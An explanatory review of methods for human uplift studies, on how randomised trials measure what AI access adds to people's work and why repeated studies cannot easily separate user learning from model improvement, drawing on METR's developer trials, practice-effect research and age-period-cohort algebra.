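# Separating user learning from model capability gains in human uplift studies

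## What a human uplift study measures

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Most are randomised trials, in which researchers give some participants the AI, withhold it from others and compare the results. Economists run them to estimate how much AI raises workers' output. AI developers and governments run them to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the results inform decisions about releasing it.

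Results can differ between two human uplift studies because the model changed, because the users changed, or both. Developers replace their models every few months. Between studies, users may also get more practice at the task, become better at working with AI, and come to expect more of it. Any of these changes in users can raise or lower the result even if the model stays the same.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, report a trial of the simplest kind. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina for an online exercise that took about 20 minutes. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information about a business problem, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work either alone or with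 an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. Among people with less education, those with the assistant scored 1.242 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than those without it. Among people with more education, the difference was 0.834. These differences are the uplift, which is performance with the AI minus performance in a stated comparison condition.

Each participant has two potential outcomes, the score they would get with the AI and the score they would get without it, and their uplift is the difference between the two. Only one of these scores can be observed, because someone who has just solved a problem with the AI cannot go back and solve it for the first time alone. Studies can still estimate the average uplift by randomly assigning participants either to use the AI or to work alone as the control group. Random assignment makes the two groups similar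 in ability, motivation and everything else, apart from chance differences, so the control group's average score is roughly what the AI group would have averaged without help.

This is a between-person comparison because it compares different groups of people. A within-person comparison measures the same people under both conditions. This removes differences between individuals, but participants carry whatever they learned in the first condition into the second.

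The uplift a study measures depends on the comparison condition as well as the AI. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany to work with ChatGPT Pro or with no internet at all, and found that the AI raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task. They chose the no-internet condition because apprentices take their vocational examinations without internet access. A control group with a search engine would probably have scored higher, making the measured uplift smaller.

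Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial), because some of these trials find that AI does not improve performance. Organisations also disagree about what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help that AI might give to bad actors, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. OpenAI's definition doesn't involve human users, so a reader who applies it to a trial with human participants will credit the model with whatever the users contributed.

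The same guidelines include a template for stating a result, which covers the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the Argentine trial, the statement would be roughly that among adults aged 25 to 45 with less education, doing one short business task in late 2025, access to a GPT-4.1 assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations compared with working alone. Claims about other populations, tasks, kinds of AI access or periods would need more evidence.

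### Four inputs to performance

A participant's score depends on at least four things, which can be written as a function:

Y = f(m, p, s, e)

Here m is the model, with m = 0 for no AI, and p is the person's practice at the task. The letter s stands for elicitation skill, the ability to get good work from an AI system by prompting it, checking its output and choosing what to delegate. The last input, e, is what the person expects of the AI. The task, the time limit and the pay matter too, but a study can hold those fixed. The uplift from a model A is then

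U = f(A, p, s, e₁) − f(0, p, s, e₀)

with averages taken over the participants. The study varies m on purpose. The lottery treats the other three inputs differently.

The two groups have equal practice on average when the trial begins, but that can change because the AI can affect how much people learn from doing the work. After the main exercise, Cruces and colleagues asked everyone further questions about the business problem, without the assistant. Lower-education participants who had used it earlier scored about 0.171 standard deviations higher than the controls. That difference is small after 20 minutes, but in a trial lasting months the gap could grow much larger, in favor of either group.

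Elicitation skill also starts out equal across the two groups, but it still affects the measured uplift because the controls have no AI to prompt. The trial therefore measures uplift at whatever level of skill the participants brought. Brosch and colleagues found generally larger effects among apprentices who rated their own AI literacy above the median. The pattern came mainly from survey items about using AI effectively, and less from items about how the technology works. This evidence is only suggestive, since the apprentices rated themselves and AI literacy was not randomly assigned. Skilled use also doesn't guarantee a large uplift. In the Argentine chat logs, participants with higher education used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts, but they gained less from it because they would have outperformed the less-educated participants without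 it.

Random assignment balances participants' earlier beliefs about AI across the groups, but not the expectations they form once they see whether they have the AI. Those expectations may change how people work. Someone with the assistant may try harder or make less effort, and someone without it may give up early. The formula therefore uses e₁ for expectations with the AI and e₀ for expectations without it. An expectation effect is a change in performance, effort or ratings caused by what a person believes about the AI. It is part of the measured uplift unless the study design removes it.

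Random assignment balances the groups only within a single trial. If one trial runs this year and another runs next year, each will have two comparable groups, but random assignment doesn't make this year's participants comparable with next year's.

### Three questions with different answers

The exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its estimand. Three estimands often go under the one name of uplift:

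- **Uplift today.** How much does this model help these people now?
- **Uplift after learning.** How much would the same model help them once they had learned to use it?
- **The model effect.** How much better would the same people do with the new model than with the old one, if nothing else about them changed?

Suppose a group of analysts scores 40 out of 100 on a task without AI and 50 with model A. After three months of working with model A, they score 62 with it, while comparable analysts without AI still score 40. Suppose also that the first group would have scored 54 with the newer model B on the first day. Uplift today is then 10 points, uplift after learning is 22, and the model effect is 4. The learning effect, the change that comes from users' experience while the model stays the same, is 12, three times the model effect.

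With other numbers, the order could be reversed. The model effect might also be larger for the analysts after three months than on the first day, if only experienced users can exploit what model B adds. That extra effect, which appears only when better-adapted users have a better model, is an interaction. A company that tests model A in January and model B in April gets one number that combines all of these effects, and it would need a two-by-two table of users and models to separate them.

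A manager deciding whether to buy model A this month needs to know its uplift today. A safety team deciding whether to release the model would find uplift after learning more useful, since the model may stay in use while people get better at using it. Someone asking how fast AI is improving needs to know the model effect.

Trials of the Argentine kind measure uplift today. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan that shows how much this can differ from uplift after learning. One group received an AI assistant for judicial work and training in how to use it. Another received the same assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and a control group took the general course without the assistant. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who received it with only the general course.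 They also used it differently, with more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal queries, where errors are harder to catch. Courts with more of these judges resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3 percent at the median level of exposure.

A trial with only the general course would have accurately measured judges who had hardly learned to use the tool, but it would have been a poor guide to what the tool could do for them. The fourfold figure measures use of the tool, not performance. The specific training also raised judges' expectations of the AI along with their skill, so the design cannot separate the effects of the two.

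Few studies have looked at learning directly. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) describes a reanalysis of 74 studies in which people worked with AI on tasks ranging from classifying images to writing code. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants feedback on what the right answer would have been, and none varied that feedback experimentally. In the studies with both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone, whereas on average across all 74 they did worse. Beating the better of the two is a stricter test than uplift, which compares the pair only with the human working alone. The finding also comes from comparing studies that may differ in other ways, and the researchers leave open whether it carries over to chatbots. Still, most of these experiments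 gave people little chance to learn when the AI was right, so they provide little evidence about performance after learning.

Measuring the model effect requires comparing two models, with or without a group that has no AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, randomly assigned people to an older or a newer model for the same task.

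### What practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues asked people who run uplift studies what goes wrong in them. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Fourteen of the 16 worked at institutions in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology or biological risk, with a median of 110 participants. Three of the studies were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews include experience missing from the literature. Interviews can identify problems practitioners have encountered, but they cannot measure how large the effects are.

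Several of the experts' concerns correspond closely to the four inputs, including elicitation skill. The expert from the AI company thought that a complete novice would show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning about generative AI. Experts suggested screening participants for AI skill, balancing the groups on it, adjusting for it in the analysis, or giving everyone introductory training. Balancing prevents the groups from differing in skill by chance, which is a real risk with 110 people. Training shifts what the study estimates from uplift today towards uplift after learning, so a report that doesn't mention the training will mislead anyone who wants to know about untrained users.

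The model can also change during a study. Paskov and colleagues treat this as the only challenge on their list that is specific to language models, with little precedent in earlier trials. A provider may alter the model, its safety filters or its tools without telling anyone. One cybersecurity expert had noticed many more refusals from nominally the same model, and warned that a three-month study could end up "comparing apples and oranges". If an update reaches every participant at the same point, the comparison with the control group can still be valid, but the result describes a system that changed over time rather than a particular model. If it reaches only some participants, people in the same group have received different treatments. The experts suggest using a snapshot, a fixed version that the provider keeps available for the whole study.

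Expectations proved harder to deal with. Blinding means keeping participants, graders or analysts from knowing which condition applies, but people who are chatting with an AI know it. Researchers can blind the graders, which stops the graders' beliefs from biasing the scores but doesn't stop participants' expectations from affecting their effort. Paskov and colleagues conclude that the researcher has to decide whether expectations are a nuisance or a part of realistic use. The choice depends on the estimand. An employer who wants to know what will happen in the office can reasonably leave expectations in, since employees will have them too, but they are a source of error in a claim about the model's capability.

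The experts were most doubtful about comparisons across models and over time. One complained that studies conflate uplift today with the uplift people would get after a few years of getting better at using AI. Another pointed out that even if a study were repeated with the same group six months later, the participants would be more used to language models. Researchers also can't rerun an old study on a new model as they would rerun a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for AI systems), because they would have to recruit new participants. The comparison condition changes too. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, and a control group working with "ordinary tools" has more help each year as AI becomes part of everyday software. A new model could therefore show a smaller uplift than its predecessor even though people do better work with it.

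## Why repeated studies cannot tell better users from better models

When a company repeats an uplift study on its staff after a year, the calendar date, the model version and the users' experience have usually advanced together. If the uplift has grown, collecting the same kind of data from more people over more months would not show how much each contributed.

### Date, start date and time since starting

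The difficulty comes from an exact relation that holds for every user of AI:

date = start date + time since starting

Someone who began using AI in March and takes a test in September has six months of experience. The test date, the start date and the time between them each represent something that may affect uplift. If everyone uses the newest model, the test date represents the model version. The time between the dates represents experience. The start date represents the kind of person, because people who take up AI early may be more technically skilled than those who take it up late. Any two of these determine the third, so researchers cannot change one while holding the other two constant.

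Suppose each contributes a steady number of points per month. Leaving out a constant,

uplift = a·d + b·s + c·t, where d = s + t

Here d is the date, s the start date and t the time since starting, all in months. Since s + t − d is always zero, adding any multiple k of it changes nothing:

uplift = (a − k)·d + (b + k)·s + (c + k)·t

Every value of k fits the data equally well. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) sets out the same algebra for studies of ageing, where a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth.

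For example, suppose that newer models add 2 points of uplift a month, experience adds 1 point a month, and early and late starters are alike. Now suppose instead that newer models add 3 points a month, nobody learns, and each month's new starters are 1 point weaker than the previous month's. A person who starts in month 3 and takes the test in month 6 has an uplift of 15 points in both cases (2 × 6 + 1 × 3 and 3 × 6 − 1 × 3). The two cases also give the same uplift for every other pair of start and test dates, so a regression on even a million such observations could not show which is true.

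Researchers can get a single answer only by adding an assumption. Hall, Mairesse and Turner (2005), in *Identifying Age, Cohort and Period Effects in Scientific Research Productivity*, faced this problem when they studied how the output of 465 French physicists changed with age. A common remedy is to assume that two of the effects are equal, for example that the youngest and oldest physicists are equally productive. Hall and colleagues point out that different assumptions of this kind fit the data equally well but give different estimates, so researchers cannot use the fit to tell which assumption is right.

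An analyst can also make such an assumption without noticing. Leaving a variable out of a regression amounts to assuming it has no effect, as *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* observes about research on autism. A regression of uplift on model version alone therefore assumes users learned nothing. Giving each person their own baseline, a standard way to allow for differences between people, doesn't help, because the baseline absorbs the start date but date and experience still rise together month by month for everyone. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) warns that statistical software may then drop an arbitrary variable and print estimates anyway.

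A control group corrects for changes that also affect people working without AI, such as an easier set of tasks in the second year. But the remaining uplift still combines the effects of the newer model and the users' extra experience.

The data still narrow the possibilities. In the example above, each person's uplift rises by 3 points a month under both accounts. If neither models nor users get worse over time, newer models contribute between 0 and 3 points of that rise. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, a study of time spent alone, similarly finds the full range of answers consistent with its data. It also notes that fifty years of attempts to find a single answer have all relied on untestable assumptions.

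Sudden changes are easier to interpret, because only the linear parts of the three effects can't be separated. If uplift jumps in the week a new model comes out, experience is an unlikely cause, since users rarely gain much skill in a week. Researchers need frequent measurements around the release to see such a jump, so two studies a year apart aren't enough. The size of the jump also excludes any benefit that arrives slowly as people discover what the new model can do.

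Hall and colleagues conclude that "no experiment can be devised" to separate age, birth year and calendar year in a completely general model. Separating user learning from model improvement is easier, because a physicist's age follows from the birth year and the calendar year, whereas people use the newest model only out of habit. A researcher can give someone last year's model today if the developer still offers it. Time since starting is also only a rough measure of experience, since two people who began in the same month may have used AI for very different numbers of hours. Recording the model and the hours of use helps if the two vary independently, which they don't when everyone upgrades at once and practises at a steady rate.

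### Two ways to split a gain of 12 points

This table shows what the company would need to know. The numbers are invented, and each is the uplift, in points, over working without AI.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Newcomers to AI | 10 | 16 |
| Experienced users | 14 | 22 |

The first study tests newcomers with the old model and finds an uplift of 10 points. The second tests experienced users with the new model and finds 22. Neither study measures the uplifts of 14 and 16 points for the other two combinations of user and model.

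The total gain is 12 points. If the users had gained their experience before the model changed, their uplift would have gone from 10 to 14 and then to 22, making the learning effect 4 points and the model effect 8. If the new model had arrived first, uplift would have gone from 10 to 16 and then to 22, making each effect 6 points. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new model adds 6 points for newcomers and 8 for experienced users.

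The 2 extra points are the interaction:

22 − 14 − 16 + 10 = 2

Researchers can report the gain as 4 points from learning, 6 from the model and 2 from the interaction, which appear only when experienced users have the new model. This avoids having to choose which to count first. Splitting the interaction equally would give 5 for learning and 7 for the model, but the equal split is a convention. For a practical decision, the relevant figure depends on the users' experience. A firm whose staff already know the old model well would gain 8 points by upgrading, while a firm with new staff would gain 6.

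The 10 and the 22 alone are not enough to work out even these limited disagreements. If experienced users would have scored 22 with the old model and newcomers 10 with the new one, the whole gain would come from learning. If those two scores were reversed, the whole gain would come from the model. The two studies would produce the same results in both cases.

Filling in one missing cell gives one of the two splits, but measuring the interaction requires all four cells. Researchers can fill in the cell for experienced users on the old model only if the developer keeps that model available. To test newcomers on the new model, they need people who have little experience with AI but otherwise resemble the first study's participants. Such people become harder to find as more of the workforce uses AI.

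### METR's two trials with software developers

METR has run two trials that appear at first to measure AI progress over 2025. Both involved developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Because they randomized tasks rather than people, every developer could work under both conditions. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none.

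Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. After an adjustment for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer).

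METR began the second trial in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 returning, 47 new |
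| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Projects | Large and mature | 143 code repositories, including smaller and newer ones |
| AI tools | Mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Newer tools, with growing use of agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Change in task time when AI was allowed | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%); new: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

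The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the two estimates are treated as independent, a rough calculation from their intervals puts the change at slightly more than two standard errors. But it isn't necessarily the effect of better models. The first estimate covers all 16 original developers and the second only the 10 who came back, so even this comparison doesn't hold the group of people fixed.

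The returning developers had better models in late 2025. They may also have relied more on agents, which can search a project, edit files and run commands. Cursor already included an agent in the first trial, but open-source developers increasingly used such tools, including Claude Code and Codex, throughout 2025. The returning developers also gained experience with AI over the same months, although researchers dispute how much experience with the tools mattered in the first trial. As with the 10 and the 22, we can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of more experienced users, and METR's trials also differed in other ways.

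Timing became less reliable, for example. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues checked the developers' own records against screen recordings. On tasks with both, the slowdown was 24 percent by the records and 25 percent by the recordings. By late 2025, some developers were starting an agent on one task and working on something else while they waited. AI could look slower or faster depending on whether they counted the waiting time. Some also said that AI changed the kind of task they attempted or the quality of the finished code, and a comparison of times measures neither.

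### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) considers selection the most serious problem in the later trial. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The cut in pay probably made this worse, though METR thinks the main cause was developers' rising expectations of AI.

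METR believes that these choices make its estimate too low. The trial lost the people and tasks with the highest expected uplift, so an average over the rest would understate the benefit. Unfinished work could have the same effect. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

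This reasoning depends on developers being roughly right about where AI helps. Their forecasts in the first trial were wrong on average, but they might still have known which tasks would benefit more than others. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this in METR's published data. The estimated reduction in completion time was about 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5 percent on the others, and 6 percent overall.

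TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as the highest estimates in the data. These assumptions raised the overall figure to roughly 20 percent. This illustrates how much selection could matter, but it is not a corrected result, because nobody observed the missing tasks. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and reported no margins of error.

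This bias seems to have grown between the two trials, so comparing them does not cancel it out, as it mostly would if the bias had stayed the same size. During recruitment for the first trial, no developer objected to working without AI on half of their tasks. After it ended, one said they would probably not take part again for that reason. By the second trial, the objection was common enough to undermine the study. If selection lowered the later estimate more than the earlier one, the benefit of AI to developers grew by more than the difference between the published estimates. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

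Even without selection, the trials would have measured only the combined effect of better AI and more experienced users. METR is considering several changes, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person can use AI for every task or for none. That would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. METR could also give everyone a fixed task, which would allow a direct comparison of two models, as in its later pilot with an older and a newer model.

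### What the new recruits can show about learning

Comparing the 47 new developers with the 10 returning ones seems to separate user experience from model improvements. Both groups worked in the same months and could choose from the same models, so the models' release dates cannot explain the difference between 18 and 4 percent. The 14-point gap could be read as the effect of the returning developers' extra experience.

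That would require the two groups to be alike in every other respect, and they weren't. METR recruited the new developers from a more diverse set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Becker and colleagues had found signs in the first trial that AI helps less in large projects that developers know well. That evidence alone suggests the new recruits should have benefited more than the returning developers, but the estimates show them benefiting less. Experience might explain this, but so might the choice of tasks or the kind of person willing to return for a third of the pay. The gap is also only about as large as its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

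METR's 47 new recruits may already have used AI, since many developers used AI tools throughout 2025 without taking part in any trial. Their results therefore cannot show how much the new model helps people who are new to AI. To estimate that, METR would have to know how many hours each developer had spent with AI and compare developers who worked on similar projects.

The new recruits help answer a narrower question, whether returning developers improved because they had taken part in the first trial. That trial included training in Cursor and regular feedback, which could have produced the improvement. The new recruits had neither, yet their estimate was also well below the 19 percent slowdown of early 2025. This makes it less likely that taking part in the first trial explains the whole change, although the difference in projects weakens the comparison.

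### A model that went away for 19 days

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) explains why it can be misleading to compare people who still use older models with people who have upgraded by the same date. People who adopt new models first may be more experienced. Someone who uses several models may also give the hardest tasks to the strongest one, which makes it look worse because hard tasks take longer and fail more often.

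Hua found a case where users had to switch models for reasons outside their control. In June 2026, three days after users began working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most went back to Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker Anthropic model. They were therefore using an older model even as time passed and they gained experience, which almost never happens in ordinary use.

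Hua tracked the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) of 297 of these developers and measured the share that the project accepted, or merged, within seven days. To account for anything else that happened in the same weeks, Hua compared the changes in this share with those among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Fable 5 appeared in 82.3 percent of the 297 developers' pull requests before the suspension and in 0.9 percent during it. Yet access to the model raised the merge rate by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from -1.4 to 4.3.

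These developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned. Someone who compared only the first and last figures might have credited the new model with the whole increase, although half of it had appeared while the model was unavailable.

Hua's small estimate is weaker evidence about the model's capability than it may seem. Developers were already getting about 93 percent of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample Hua checked, the developer who opened the pull request had also merged it in 95 percent of cases, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge was a weak test of quality. After access returned, only 26.9 percent of the developers' pull requests named Fable 5. Developers had three days of use before the suspension and two weeks of partial use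 afterwards, so they had little time to learn what the new model could do that the old one could not.

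## How people improve with practice on the task and with the AI

People who use an AI system at work for a few months can improve in three ways. They can get better at the task, as an analyst does after writing twenty market reports. They can learn the interface, including how to attach a file or undo a change the AI has made. They can also learn where the AI is strong and where it fails, so they know what work to give it and which answers to check. In the formula for performance, learning the task raises p, the person's practice. Learning the interface and the AI's strengths and failures raises s, elicitation skill.

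### What a control group removes

A practice effect is improvement from repeating a task or test, with or without AI. Researchers often remove it with a control group. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* explains that researchers evaluating a mathematics course, for example, may give an untrained group the same tests and subtract what that group gains from repetition alone.

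An uplift study can do the same. Suppose one group works with AI in January and with a newer model in April, while a control group does the same tasks on the same dates without AI. If the parts of each gain simply add up, and expectations stay the same, then

gain with AI = T₁ + I + K + M

gain without AI = T₀

T₁ and T₀ are what the two groups gain from learning the task. I is the gain from learning the interface, K the gain from learning the AI's strengths and failures, and M the gain from the better model. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

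M + I + K + (T₁ − T₀)

Comparing with a control group removes the effect of task learning only if both groups learn the task equally fast. The comparison never removes I or K, because the control group doesn't use the AI and so can't learn about it.

AI users may learn the task more slowly if the AI does the work that would have taught them. Suppose the controls improve by 8 points, while the AI users gain only 3 from knowing the task better. A new model that adds 6 points would then seem to add only 1 after subtracting the controls' gain, even if nobody's elicitation skill had changed. If the AI explains the task well, its users may instead learn faster than the controls, and their extra learning will look like an improvement in the model.

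How people use the AI can determine which of these happens. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which undergraduates reviewed construction engineering material. Some had only the lecture slides, some also had an AI assistant, and some had the assistant and a structured method for prompting it. On a later test without AI, students who had used the AI in their own way scored about the same on average as those with slides alone (15.73 and 15.35), while those with the prompting method scored considerably higher (18.86).

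How well people work with an AI is a poor sign of how much they have learned. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a 2023 trial in which 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions. Those who had OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, did 1.67 standard deviations better during the training than those who didn't, but the two groups scored almost the same on a test without AI straight afterwards.

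Researchers can check for unequal learning by giving everyone a final test without AI, as Cruces and colleagues did in Argentina. Equal scores don't guarantee that the subtraction is right, because practice may help people less when they have AI. Learning to write database queries helps an analyst a lot when working alone, but little if the AI already writes them correctly.

### The shape of the learning curve

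Practice usually brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, compare the two formulas that psychologists have most often used for the time a task takes:

power: time = α + βN^(−r)

exponential: time = α + βe^(−rN)

N is the amount of practice, usually the number of attempts. α is the completion time a person approaches after long practice, β sets how much they can improve, and r sets how fast. In the exponential formula, each attempt brings the same fraction of the remaining improvement, while in the power formula that fraction shrinks with practice.

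Both formulas assume that people learn fastest at the start. Evans and colleagues add a delay, τ, for people who make little progress until they find a better method:

delayed exponential: time = α + β(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

Suppose someone needs 60 minutes for their first task and would eventually need 20. The table gives the minutes they would take on later tasks under each curve. The power curve has β = 40 and r = 0.5. The exponential has β = 50 and r = 0.223, which removes a fifth of the remaining gap to 20 minutes with each task. The delayed curve also has r = 0.223, with β = 40.5 and τ = 20.

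| Task | Power | Exponential | Delayed exponential |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 57.9 |
| 16 | 30.0 | 21.4 | 35.3 |
| 64 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At the fourth task, the power and exponential curves differ by half a minute, so four practice tasks could not show which curve a person is on. By the sixteenth, a person on the power curve can still improve by 10 minutes, while a person on the exponential curve can improve by little more than one. Someone on the delayed curve hardly seems to be learning by the fourth task, although most of their improvement is still ahead.

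Early researchers favoured the power formula because it fitted their averages better. But people who each follow an exponential curve at their own speed can produce an average that looks like a power curve, since the fast learners finish early and only the slow ones are still improving later. When Evans and colleagues fitted the curves while allowing for differences between people, the delayed exponential fitted best in a clear majority of the kinds of task. Those were laboratory tasks such as mental arithmetic and searching memory, so we can infer little from the fitted speeds about months of work with AI. The averaging problem applies to any group, however, so a company's average can go on improving long after most of its staff have stopped learning.

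The bend in these curves can help researchers distinguish user learning from model improvements. If people improve sharply over their first few tasks regardless of which month they start, a new model is unlikely to be the cause.

### Gains from taking a test twice

Psychologists have measured practice effects most thoroughly with tests of cognitive ability, which job applicants and patients often take more than once. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, combined results from 107 samples totalling 134,436 people. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The gains were larger when people received coaching and when they took an identical test. Calamia, Markon and Tranel (2012), in *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around*, analysed nearly 1,600 estimates from neuropsychological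 tests. The size of the change often depended on people's age, their diagnosis, the time between tests and whether the second test used new questions.

New questions reduce the gain from retaking a test but don't remove it. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of ways to produce test questions by computer, cites meta-analyses that put the average gain at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations with identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 with alternate ones. *Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)*, a paper on testing people with multiple sclerosis, explains that someone who takes a memory test twice may remember particular words from the list, which a new list prevents. They may also have found a strategy, such as naming each abstract figure, that works just as well on new figures.

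The new questions also have to differ in more than appearance. The review of question-writing found that when only surface features change, people often gain almost as much as they would on an identical test. Researchers who reuse a business case in an uplift study and change only the company and product should therefore expect nearly the full practice effect.

Waiting between tests may not fully remove the gain from practice, since some of it can last for years. Extra practice beforehand may work better. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, a study of patients after surgery, cites evidence that scores rise most between the first and second tests and level off after three or four. Speed may take longer to level off. In *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018) combined 36 studies with 21,810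 people and found that response times kept falling over as many as four tests, without levelling off. They fell more on complex tasks than on simple ones. These were short tests of mental speed, but the result is a reason for caution in trials that measure how long work takes, such as METR's.

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is small compared with the uplift of 0.834 or 1.242 in the Argentine trial. But the difference between a model and its successor may be much smaller than the difference between a model and no AI, in which case a practice effect could account for the whole difference between the two models.

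### The dispute over experience with Cursor

Researchers disagree about how much elicitation skill mattered in METR's first trial, in which tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. Of the 16 developers, 93 percent had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44 percent had ever used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought this explained much of the slowdown. In his view, AI tools are much harder to learn than most people expect, and developers who add them to the way they already work get slower while they learn. Willison pointed to the one developer known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, who had been faster with AI.

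Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that some earlier trials had found that AI sped up developers who had no more experience with their tools than METR's had, so inexperience alone cannot explain why METR's result was different. But this doesn't show that METR's developers had nothing left to learn. AI may take more skill to use in a codebase of a million lines than in a small exercise, such as the very basic web server that developers wrote in one of the earlier trials.

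Rush also noted that expert forecasters knew how experienced the developers were and still predicted a large speedup. Before the results were known, most outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked only about prompting. People generally thought Cursor was easy to pick up for anyone used to VS Code, the editor it is based on. The experts evidently did not expect a long learning curve, but they were also wrong about the trial's result. Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, which the trial could not test.

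Becker and colleagues looked for signs of learning and found that AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as those who didn't. The slowdown also changed little when they excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI allowed. But developers completed only 8.5 such tasks on average, so excluding all eight left little data.

They then grouped the tasks by how many hours of Cursor experience the developer had at the time, counting both use before the trial and hours spent on tasks with AI allowed. They saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Above 50 hours, tasks took roughly 25 percent less time with AI, but all of these tasks came from the developer Willison mentioned. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed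 this developer down, and including their tasks reduces the estimated speedup above 50 hours to about zero.

The correction removes the best evidence for a steep learning curve, though data from two developers could not have been conclusive. The analysis makes it unlikely that a few more hours of training would have turned the slowdown into a speedup. It cannot rule out a delayed learning curve, in which people improve little for 50 hours and a lot after 200.

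Testing only very experienced users would create another problem. Rush and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI may become worse at programming without it. METR's trial compared each developer's work with and without AI, so a loss of skill would make AI look more helpful even if work done with it had not improved. Researchers can detect this by reporting separate times with and without AI for tasks of similar difficulty, as well as the ratio between them.

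### Trials that teach people to use AI

People choose how many hours they spend with AI, so those with the most experience may differ in other ways. Comparisons by measured skill have the same problem. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. The AI raised performance on average, but the gains were very uneven. Participants' ability to prompt the model and to filter and verify its output predicted who gained most, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. The study randomized access to the AI but not this ability, so something else about the skilled participants could explain their larger gains.

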